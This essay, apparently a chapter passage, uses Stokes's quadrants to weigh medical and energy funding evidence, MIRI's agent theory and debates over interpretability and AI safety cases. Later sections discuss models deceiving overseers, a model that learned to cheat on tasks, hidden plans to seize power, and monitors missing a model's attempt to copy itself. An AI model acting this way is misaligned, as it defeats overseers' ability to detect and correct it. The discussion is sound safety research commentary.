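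Li and colleagues report no systematic relationship between basic research and patents because the answer depends on what "applied" means. Applied research did slightly better if the term means aiming at a disease, but slightly worse if it means working on a topic that the funder chose. Multiplying the two estimates gives the following odds for grants that were not patient-oriented, relative to a grant that named no disease and came from the scientist's own proposal.

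| | Scientist proposed the topic | NIH solicited the topic |
|---|---|---|
| **No disease in the abstract** | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| **Disease in the abstract** | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Multiplying the two effects is valid only if they don't interact, which the model assumes. On that assumption, the grants that did best had a use in view and left the choice of topic to the scientist. This fits the idea that purpose and freedom are separate. It does not show that soliciting research makes it worse. The agency may request work on problems that scientists avoid because they are hard, and then even a well-run request would produce fewer patents. Other features of a grant mattered more than any of these labels. A new grant had 35% lower odds than the continuation of an existing one.

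The study has a larger gap as a test of Stokes, because its measures partly capture use but don't capture whether the scientist wanted fundamental understanding. Disease-oriented grants include work like Pasteur's and work like Edison's, and the study averages them together. Suppose half of the disease-oriented grants were of each kind, and that patents cited 50% of the first and 20% of the second. The average would be 35%, which is what Li and her co-authors found. It would also be 35% if patents cited 35% of each kind, so the data can't distinguish between a large advantage for Pasteur's quadrant and none.

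The measure of use is doubtful too, because it depends on the words in an abstract and nobody asked the scientists what they were trying to do. A biologist asking a medical agency for money has good reason to mention a disease. Li and her co-authors checked the measure against the institute that considers itself most responsible for basic research. Only 19% of its grants were disease-oriented, against 54% elsewhere, so the words carry some information.

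The comparison may contain little pure basic research. The NIH's stated mission is to seek fundamental knowledge of living systems and to apply it to health. If research counts as use-inspired whenever a possible use helped to choose the question, even if only the funder had that use in mind, then a yeast study that the agency funded for the sake of medicine is use-inspired. Nearly the whole sample would then lie on the right-hand side of Stokes's table. The result would mean that, within an agency devoted to health, research with a distant use proves useful about as often as research with a near one, but it wouldn't tell us how either compares with research that nobody chose for its use.

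Patent citations also overstate some benefits of research and miss others. Applicants may cite articles only to satisfy the law, without having learned anything from them. The study also counts only articles that patents cite directly, so it misses a basic result that inspired the cited article. This probably understates the benefits of the most fundamental research most. And a patent on a valuable drug counts the same as one on a product that nobody buys, so the figures for approved drugs are useful even though they are so small.

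### Papers and patents from energy research

The US Department of Energy funds basic research through its Office of Science and applied research through separate offices such as Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE). In 2009 the department gained a third kind of funder, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). Congress modelled ARPA-E on DARPA and asked it both to advance fundamental science and to turn discoveries into technology.

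Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017), in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, used the department's new agency, ARPA-E, to test whether energy research does better when it doesn't have to be labelled basic or applied. They examined nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, mostly to businesses and universities, and searched databases for the resulting articles, which they took as a sign of discovery, and patents, which they took as a sign of invention. ARPA-E awards had at least five times the odds of producing both an article and a patent, compared with similar awards from the rest of the department.

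Multiplying the odds of an event by five multiplies its probability by less than five, because the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If 2% of ordinary awards produced both an article and a patent, five times the odds would mean 9.3%, or 4.6 times as many. If 20% did, it would mean 56%, or 2.8 times as many. ITIF's *Projects funded by ARPA-E are five times more likely to produce a patent* (2018) confuses odds with probability in its title, though patents from energy awards are rare enough that the error matters little.

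In an earlier analysis for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), Goldstein reported articles and patents separately and left out projects led by the national laboratories.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one article | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

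ARPA-E's awards were larger and somewhat longer than the Office of Science's. When Goldstein controlled for award size, length, year and type of recipient, the two published at the same rate. ARPA-E still outpublished EERE by about three to one, and its odds of a patent were also about three times as high.

At least for whole agencies, ARPA-E's record is probably the best quantitative evidence against the trade-off between understanding and use that the old line from basic to applied research implies. The agency aimed at technology, yet it published as much as the Office of Science, which is devoted to basic science, and other researchers cited its articles as often. The comparison of article quality is weaker than it looks, though. The National Academies report that ARPA-E did as well as the Office of Science in top journals, but the top journals here are the 40 most cited in energy and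 fuels, so a fundamental result in a physics journal wouldn't count.

The figure for producing both an article and a patent is easy to overinterpret, because an agency that was simply better at getting each could produce the same result even if discovery and invention did nothing for each other. If, within each office, awards that published were no more likely to patent than the rest, then 0.44 × 0.13, or 5.7%, of ARPA-E awards would do both, against 0.5% for the Office of Science and 0.9% for EERE. ARPA-E's rate would already be more than six times that of either other office, before any controls. Goldstein and Narayanamurti concluded in 2017 that the two activities form a unity, but in the version published in *Research Policy* in 2018 they wrote more cautiously of a "productive overlap".

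ARPA-E may not belong in Pasteur's quadrant. Hart and Kearney put it there because it supports projects that bridge the gap between basic research and commercial use. But such projects sit in the middle of the old line from basic to applied research, whereas Pasteur's quadrant is the corner of Stokes's diagram where both aims are strong. The National Academies call ARPA-E an applied research programme. Articles and patents don't settle the question, because an engineer can publish the performance of a new battery without explaining why it works, and a scientist can understand something deeply without patenting it. As in the medical study, people's aims have to be guessed from what they produced.

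ARPA-E also differs from the other offices in how it chooses and runs its projects. The Office of Science relies on peer review, which Hart and Kearney think tends to reward established people and proven approaches. ARPA-E leaves much of the choice to programme directors, who serve for three to five years and can back a project that most of their peers would reject. They then monitor it closely. In a programme on power electronics, the National Academies' committee counted ten or more contacts a year with each project, and the agency cancelled two of the fourteen projects within two years. Programme directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies, and each team prepares a plan for getting its technology to market. Any of these differences could explain the results, as could the kind of applicant who wants such a grant.

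Close supervision also fits awkwardly with Narayanamurti's own views. He argues elsewhere that funders should focus on people, because a focus on projects "mis-controls research" by trying to remove the uncertainty from exploring the unknown. Yet ARPA-E, which he and Goldstein present as a success, sets technical milestones for every project. Milestones may do less harm than he thinks, at least when the programme director understands the work and can change them, or ARPA-E might have learned more without them. We can't tell which from a comparison between agencies, because no office in it differed from ARPA-E only in its use of milestones.

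Goldstein later led a study of start-ups that partly answers the worry that any public money would have had the same effect. UMass Amherst reports that companies ARPA-E funded in 2010 went on to patent at twice the rate of similar firms, while clean-energy start-ups funded by other government programmes had no such advantage. This strengthens the case for ARPA-E as a funder of inventions, but it adds little on use-inspired basic research because the comparison measures patenting rather than new understanding.

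These outcomes were also measured early. ARPA-E projects that produced a patent took four years on average, and many of the awards were younger than that when Goldstein counted. The breakthroughs that the agency exists to produce are rarer still. Azoulay and colleagues, including Goldstein, point out that budget decisions come too soon for anyone to measure how often a funder finds a one-in-a-thousand idea. By early 2017 ARPA-E had funded 580 project teams. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of such a breakthrough, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^580, or about 44%. Even an agency doing exactly what Congress wanted would therefore more likely than not have produced no breakthrough of this kind.

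## Agent theory: basic research with a distant use

Agent theorists study agents in general and hope to make smarter-than-human AI safe, but they can't test their ideas on such an AI because nobody has one. The best-known statements of the field's purpose come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### Problems that computing power would not solve

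MIRI (2015) looked for problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, the computer can make predictions by treating every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the world, discarding those that don't fit its observations, and favouring the simplest of the rest. But these programs only predict what the computer's sensors will register, and nothing in them marks which part represents carbon atoms, so the computer can't count the diamonds in a predicted future. Even if somebody labelled the atoms, the labels might stop making sense once the computer switched to a theory of protons and electrons. Rewarding the computer with a score doesn't solve the problem either, since the plan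 with the highest score may be to tamper with whatever produces the score.

MIRI chose a problem only if mathematicians could already make progress on it, ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it, and people could not safely leave it to a machine. The first condition is close to what Stokes called scientific promise, and the last to what he called social need. Research chosen this way seems to be use-inspired basic research.

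MIRI did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms. It compared its work to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on how a computer could play perfect chess by searching through every possible continuation. No machine could finish that search, but solving the problem in principle produced ideas, such as the game tree, that the designers of Deep Blue used decades later to beat the world champion. MIRI wanted the same kind of in-principle solution for an agent with a goal in the real world.

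MIRI's other precedents were Alan Turing's theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. Neither is a very good example of choosing a problem for a distant use. Turing was working on a question in logic, whether a fixed procedure could decide every mathematical claim, which places him nearer to Bohr. Kolmogorov formalized a subject that insurers and statisticians had long used. Shannon is a better precedent, but he knew exactly what counted as winning at chess, whereas nobody has an exact definition of an aligned AI. MIRI also listed no attempts at early foundations that failed, so its examples can't show how often the approach works.

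### Curiosity and strategy in "Embedded Agency"

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that began as a series of posts in 2018, starts from a flaw in the usual models of rational action. These models treat the agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may pursue conflicting goals. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent could make decisions, model its surroundings, hand tasks to other agents it can trust, and keep its parts working towards the same goal.

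The closing part, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), discusses why anyone should work on these problems. Demski and Garrabrant write that the usual motivation is the risk from AI, and that most people working on the problems share it. But they presented the problems in the series as intellectual puzzles instead of as an "instrumental strategy", because they thought the strategic presentation misleads readers into expecting each problem to connect directly to a particular danger. In most cases they make no such connection. They are not imagining, for instance, that a future AI will cause trouble by being "too Bayesian".

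They argue more generally that the basic concepts people use to think about agents break down when the agent is part of its world. If developers still rely on those concepts when they build powerful systems, they will be in a bad position. Research aimed only at making systems more capable probably won't supply better concepts, because capability can come without understanding, as it did when evolution produced human brains by brute-force search.

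They say that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason we privilege these research directions" but sometimes has practical advantages. A curious researcher pays attention to what confuses her and rechecks her assumptions. One who thinks only about practical impact is more tempted to rely on a doubtful premise because she wants her early thinking to feel settled.

The two authors chose this area for strategic reasons. They follow their curiosity within it, which they think serves the strategy. They don't claim that thinking about use always ruins research, and they praise alignment work with more direct applications, which they regard as a different kind of work.

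Demski and Garrabrant's general argument is still an impact story, though it relies on very large steps. The weakest is probably the step from "developers lack these concepts" to "developers can't make their systems safe". Evolution shows that a designer can get intelligence without the concepts, but not whether safety requires them. They acknowledge that the arguments about which insights AI developers need are long, and they don't go into them.

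### Pricing claims that nobody has proved

Logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results, began with a puzzle about probability. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. Whenever A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability down to 0. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin that nobody has looked at, but not the uncertainty of a reasoner who hasn't finished a calculation.

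*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day the reasoner posts prices at which it must buy or sell, while a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. A trader is a program that reads the price history and places orders. Its daily running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

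A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues define this using the trader's possible net worths. On each day n, these are its net worths under every assignment of true and false to the claims that is consistent with the proofs published by day n. The trader exploits the market if its possible net worths across all days have a lower bound but no upper bound.

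Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes a proof on day 10, the most the trader ever stands to lose is the $4.50 it has spent by day 9, when the shares could still turn out to be worthless. From day 10, each share is worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. The reasoner's prices therefore fail the test.

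A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Their proof requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys a claim at a low price and sells it at a high price must do neither at some price in between. Roughly, their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day finds prices at which the large trader doesn't trade. The continuity requirement also handles paradoxical claims such as "this claim's price is below 50 cents", which would have no stable price if traders could react to prices with perfect precision.

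This criterion has many consequences. If a simple rule generates true claims whose proofs take longer and longer to find, a trader could profit by buying those claims whenever they were cheap. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price them near $1 long before the proofs appear. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 previously proposed requirements for good reasoning about logic, and their algorithm meets 12. No algorithm could meet all 17, because some conflict.

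Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use." The guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be extremely long. They had in mind a use in AI systems that reason about computer programs, or about their own beliefs and their effects on the world. Engineers building such a system would have to take shortcuts, and Garrabrant and colleagues thought the system would be easier to make reliable if the engineers could relate those shortcuts to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour. They also expected uses in game theory, economics and the study of mathematical reasoning.

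Work on logical induction clearly aims at fundamental understanding, but whether a use inspired it is less obvious, because the problem is much older than MIRI. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it to at least 1950, and Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking both wrote about it in 1967. People with no interest in AI safety chose to work on the question, while MIRI chose it because it expected designers of advanced AI to need an answer. The same question can belong in Bohr's quadrant for one researcher and in Pasteur's for another, as with semiconductor research before and after the transistor.

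### What a capable agent must have learned

A more recent theorem concerns agents that people can already train. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine might behave intelligently without learning such a representation. The theorem rules this out for the agents it covers.

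In this setting, an agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues showed how to recover the environment's probabilities from an agent's choices alone, by giving it either-or goals. For example, an agent might have a button that sometimes opens a door. Somebody asks it to bring about either "at most k openings in 100 presses" or "more than k openings", and its first move shows which it has picked. A competent agent tends to pick the more likely option, so if its choice switches when k is around 30, the door opens on about 30% of presses.

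If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 50% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points when n = 50, and about 1 point when n = 5,000. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Even a poor success rate is enough if the goals are long, since with δ = 0.9 the maximum error still falls to 1 point when n is about 50,000. The bound is useless at n = 1 because, as Richens and colleagues proved separately, an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

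They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The theorem covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observable ones, with a proof that requires only goals composed of two sub-goals.

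The work easily passes Stokes's test for fundamental understanding, because the theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, however it was built or trained. Richens and colleagues also have a use in mind. Some AI safety proposals require an accurate model of an agent and its surroundings, so that people can check a plan before the agent carries it out, but agents may learn to act in environments that people can't model. The researchers argue that people could extract the model from the agent, and that it would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

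But safety may not be the use that motivated the question. All four authors worked at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, and they introduce the problem by asking whether there is a shortcut to human-level AI that avoids learning a world model. That question matters to anyone who wants to build such an AI, safe or not. Stokes asked whether a use inspired the research, not which use, so the theorem belongs in Pasteur's quadrant either way. But the specific use may matter more than the quadrant to someone funding alignment research.

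The theorem is also weakest for rare events, where safety would need it most. If an event has a 1% probability, n is 50 and δ is 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the recovered model could give a rare disaster a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited horizons need not learn about rare events. They also caution that their proof shows only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

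### A use that does not exist yet

If agent theorists are sincere about their reasons, most of their work is use-inspired basic research. They chose their questions for their relevance to alignment, and Demski and Garrabrant deny that curiosity is the ultimate reason for working on them. This meets Stokes's definition, which sets no limit on how distant the use can be.

On the opposite reading, agent theory is nearer to pure basic research, because there is no working system on which to test whether its answers help. Pasteur's practical problem gave him a reason to study fermentation and spoiled vats to examine, so he could see whether a change in the process stopped the spoiling. The prospect of superhuman AI can also give a mathematician a reason to study logical uncertainty, but she has no comparable way to learn that she has solved the wrong problem. In 2016, no experiment could have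 shown that logical induction was irrelevant to making such systems safe, even if it was.

This reading is wrong about the definition but right about the label's value. The standard examples of use-inspired research, such as Pasteur's microbes and Langmuir's electronic components, involve things the researchers could handle and measure, so they are poor evidence that research benefits from a use that researchers can only imagine. Agent theorists are in one respect worse off than Bohr, who could compare his model of the atom with the light that hydrogen gives off. A proof guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by reasoning well or having a goal.

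The lack of evidence is a matter of degree, though. The 20-state experiment is very small, but it could have failed, since the recovered models might have been worthless once the agents broke the theorem's assumption. Training agents on harder tasks would give the theory more chances to fail. Logical induction is hard to test this way because its algorithm is too inefficient to be useful.

MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* proposes judging research by whether it removes a confusion, a test that needs no working system. MIRI called this "deconfusion", meaning helping people think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. A child who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student who has learned the later theory isn't. On this view, logical induction was exciting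 because MIRI could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody there could do a few years earlier, and not because of the algorithm itself.

This is a reasonable test of understanding because researchers can describe a confusion in advance and other people can check whether it remains. Philosophers and statisticians outside MIRI proposed many of the 17 requirements for logical reasoning, some decades earlier, and anyone can read the proofs that the algorithm meets 12 of the 17.

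But success on this test shows only that someone understands logical uncertainty better, not that people building AI will need that understanding. MIRI argued separately that the more powerful a system is, the more precisely its builders need to know what it means to aim it at a goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Developers who train an AI by trial and error might likewise end up with a system that pursues something other than what they trained it for. This is a good reason to want better concepts of goals, but a weaker reason to think that any particular theorem supplies them. MIRI admitted that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments rather than by demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

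The test also relies heavily on the judgement of the people who were confused, and people can stop feeling confused because they have accepted a clear but false theory. Outside critics are the obvious safeguard, but in the same statement MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because an insight about alignment might also help somebody build more capable AI. It listed the loss of outside feedback as a drawback. MIRI explained that it is very hard to predict which other ideas an insight will lead to. That may justify caution about publishing, but it also makes it harder to be confident the insight will help with alignment.

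Resolving a confusion is better evidence of usefulness when the confused people are building the systems. AI researchers disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model, and some of them were choosing designs based on their answer. The theorem of Richens and colleagues settles part of that disagreement. By contrast, MIRI reported in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and added that it hadn't intended them to.

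## From impact stories to safety cases, 2022 to 2024

Unlike agent theorists, interpretability researchers have a working system to study. They can record everything a network does, alter any part of it and run it again. But understanding a network better doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and from 2022 to 2024 the debate about impact stories was mainly about interpretability.

### Nineteen theories of impact

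In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for how mechanistic interpretability would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Some concern individual models, which developers might inspect after training and release only if they found nothing wrong. Others concern how companies behave. If they could inspect one another's systems, they might trust one another more, and one clear case of a model only pretending to behave well might persuade the whole industry to slow down. Entry 14 was the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", on the grounds that it's hard to imagine a world where understanding black-box systems doesn't help.

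Nanda had a small discussion group rate the entries. The group's favourite was using interpretability to speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers. Auditing models for deception came second, and entry 14 came 15th. Nanda warned against taking these quick ratings seriously.

He found one disagreement in the group more interesting, which was whether to use interpretability on finished models or during training. Nanda wanted to use it on finished models. He saw no way for a model to learn to hide its thoughts, because it gets no feedback during training on how it represents them internally. He doubted that the tools would keep working if they were used in training, because training would then favour models that fool the tools. Others in the group thought the tools would work better during training, when they could steer a model away from deception while it was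 still bad at it. A finished model, they thought, might have learned to avoid deceptive thoughts until it needed them. Comparing impact stories had therefore led the group to the basic question of what training teaches a model about its own internal workings.

### Two objections from 2023

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He thought other methods would work better for nearly everything people hoped to do with interpretability. The best impact story he found was that interpretability draws students into AI safety because they enjoy the subject.

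Much of Charbel-Raphaël's case concerned deception. A month later, he debated the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq in public (*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*). When the moderator asked for his strongest argument, he began with the claim that auditing models for deception was out of reach. Nanda had suggested that researchers might detect deception just by working out what random parts of a model do. Charbel-Raphaël replied that nothing in the known examples showed how this would work. In one of the best, researchers traced how GPT-2, a small early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. The analysis was long and full of simplifications, and it explained the choice of a single word. He also cited the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered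 any defence against deceptive models. In Charbel-Raphaël's view, the field had reached the second level.

Better tools might close that gap, but they would not resolve another of his points, also taken from Hubinger, that a model can be disposed to deceive people without having a plan to do so. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. An inspector who looked inside the model beforehand would find no plan because none would exist yet. Charbel-Raphaël expected easier methods to work better. He thought the first dangerous models would have to reason in written English to do anything complicated, so people could read their reasoning.

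His other main target was what Nanda called enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. A feature is something a network represents internally, such as a gun in a picture or a lie in a conversation. Charbel-Raphaël mainly objected that no feature is dangerous in itself. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking, are made of many harmless parts, so a list of features doesn't reveal them, just as a list of the atoms in a substance doesn't reveal whether it is a poison. A model that understands its own situation, for example, needs to know the date and what its users want, and removing those features would ruin the product.

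He also doubted that anyone could make the list. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons (researchers call this superposition), so a feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. Even a layer of 100 neurons has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible groups to check.

Charbel-Raphaël changed his mind about some of this in a later review of the post. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to name, had worked much better than he expected. He no longer thought a list of features was clearly impossible, though some autoencoders captured only 65% of the variation in a model's activity. He said it was a little too strong to call auditing deception "out of reach", but pointed out that the first major audits had relied on prompting models and watching what they did. He still objected that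 a feature for lying doesn't show whether a model lies.

That objection is convincing against a list of features but not against a monitor. Finding a feature for lying in a model proves little, but finding it active while the model reports on its own work might prove a lot. Some evidence comes from 2025, when OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o with a version that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Neither gave misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers linked to a toxic persona was more active in the cheating version. Interpretability picked up a difference that the behavioural test missed, although the researchers already knew which model had learned to cheat.

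### Electricity, and practical tasks as a check

Charbel-Raphaël asked whether some interpretability research was just "an exploration driven by curiosity waiting for serendipity." He wanted Google DeepMind and OpenAI to publish a plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve.

In the most popular reply to his post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, called this the wrong way to reason about new science. He asked readers to imagine describing the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical use. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little looking for questions where nature would give them useful feedback. (Galileo is an odd choice. He tried to sell the Spanish crown a method for finding longitude at sea from the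 moons of Jupiter.)

Electricity shows that research can be worth doing when nobody can say what it is for. But like Bush's examples, it was chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't help a funder decide what to support. Charbel-Raphaël similarly replied that the argument proves too much and that people can judge a research direction only by examining its particular difficulties. But Ngo had also said that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. This is a claim about scientific promise, which Stokes wanted funders to judge, and people can argue about it. One commenter thought researchers would do better to develop mathematical theories of deep learning directly and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo replied that a theory would also have to connect networks to the world they model, and that interpretability had already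 revealed fundamental phenomena such as superposition.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, answered the request for a written plan. He saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could use, such as checking which topic a model is representing internally when it answers a question. He rarely chose his daily work by reasoning backwards from those uses, because he thought it very hard to predict which abilities would emerge after years of research. He still liked to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even when another method would do the job better. He said this "keeps you honest," because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

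Shah treated practical use as a test of whether the researcher had understood anything, much as the vats of spoiled wine tested Pasteur's understanding. Use did not serve to justify the research or choose the question, as it does in an impact story. Shah acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed, because they thought practical tasks drew people away from fundamental obstacles such as superposition.

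Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked backwards from a use in more detail than anyone else in the thread. He argued that for mechanistic interpretability to reveal whether a model was deceiving people, researchers should be able to pick a part of the model at random and explain it almost completely. Roughly, a model rebuilt from their explanations should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Models rebuilt from existing explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had picked the parts that were easiest to explain.

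Greenblatt's target may be too strict, but an impact story can add this kind of target to curiosity. A researcher who adopted it would have a reason to stop choosing the easy parts, for example. Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read the 2023 post to see whether it would dissuade him. He wrote that it mostly didn't, because much of it showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and people could do better work.

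In a later review of his list, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah, though he changed course by the end of 2025. He thought it better to have many impact stories in mind than to plan carefully around one that might be fragile. The arithmetic only partly supports this view. If five independent stories each have a 17% chance of holding, like the five-link story about false answers, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.83^5, or about 61%. But nearly all of Nanda's stories need interpretability tools that work on advanced models. If the chance of getting such tools is 30%, the chance that at least one of the stories that depend on them holds is at most 30%, however many there are.

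### Whether pure curiosity counts as alignment research

A year after the electricity comment, Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, tried to say which research counts as alignment research without relying on its impact story. He thought sorting research by its effects was hopeless. Effects are hard to foresee, and researchers disagree about which ones are good. The same result can also make AI both safer and more capable, as when training on human feedback makes a model more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

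He proposed two other criteria. One is whether the research is about how models behave on average or about rare, extreme failures, which a model may show only when it expects nobody to notice. The other is how far the research seeks to understand what goes on inside the model. He distinguished engineering, which aims to make things work, from the science of behaviour and the science of cognition, and compared machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when many psychologists refused to discuss mental states. His examples, with some of the names put into plainer words, are:

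| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Making models larger | Training on human feedback | Resisting hostile inputs |
| **Science of behaviour** | Science of training methods | Supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check | Limiting the harm that untrusted models can do |
| **Science of cognition** | Interpretability based on human concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent theory |

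Ngo defined alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left. This reduces his two axes to a single line between those corners. Agent theory is at the alignment end of the line and mechanistic interpretability is close to it, regardless of why researchers do the work.

One commenter preferred to define alignment research by its goal of aligning AI systems. Ngo asked about people whose goal is simply to understand how neural networks work. The commenter replied that people interested purely in networks are doing neither alignment nor capabilities research "but basic science". He thought this was fine, though he would rather they switched to alignment.

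Ngo's counterexample was Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Ngo thought Olah had done more for alignment than almost anyone, yet under the commenter's definition, someone could read everything Olah had written and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo said he didn't know how much of Olah's motivation was concern about AI and how much was fascination with neural networks. He suspected that the fascination was unusually strong and that this was no coincidence, because intrinsic interest seemed to him one of the best predictors of great breakthroughs. He would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by networks than someone who cared deeply about AI but found networks dull. Others disagreed. One would hire the person who cares, and praised a researcher who had gained a lot by aiming to be useful, but granted that the researcher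 had built on the work of people without that aim.

Stokes's scheme resolves part of this dispute. The commenter classified research by the scientist's own motive. If the funder's or employer's aims count too, a purely curious scientist on a team that studies networks for the sake of safety is doing use-inspired basic research, and Olah's work can be classified without knowing how he feels about it. But the scheme doesn't settle whether to hire the fascinated candidate or the worried one, which depends on who makes better discoveries. Ngo supported his answer with Newton and Darwin, the same kind of evidence as the electricity example, and the other side also relied on a single example.

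### A future safety case as the use

Stokes's term entered the dispute in late 2024, when a group of AI safety researchers recommended use-inspired basic research to the whole field. They worried that companies and governments were filling AI safety with short applied projects, such as tests of a model's outputs, which can't support strong claims about more powerful systems. They also didn't want basic researchers to set their own direction. They suggested one use that everybody could share, a future safety case, instead of asking each researcher for an impact story.

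A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Other industries have long required them, and the idea was then spreading to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to explain this.

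The late-2024 proposal used nuclear power to show what a good safety case requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants engineers to show that a new reactor design has a theoretical core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. The engineers model the plant, list the faults that could start an accident, follow each fault through the safety systems that might stop it, and estimate how often each sequence would damage the core.

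In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators then fail to start 1 time in 100, and its reserve cooling also fails 1 time in 50. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which the engineers add to the frequencies of all the other sequences. Multiplying this way is valid only if the reserve cooling is no more likely to fail when the generators do. If floods cause both failures, so that the two always fail together, the frequency becomes 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000 per year, which is five times the limit. Engineers can look for such common causes because they know how flooding damages generators.

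Nobody can yet do this for an advanced AI system. A developer might measure how often each of two monitors misses a model's attempt to copy itself elsewhere, but couldn't multiply the two rates to find how often both miss it if whatever hides the attempt from one monitor also hides it from the other. Knowing when that happens requires understanding how models hide things. The group compared the present situation to estimating the risk of a reactor without nuclear physics. The comparison is fair, except that a model, unlike a reactor, might try to look safe.

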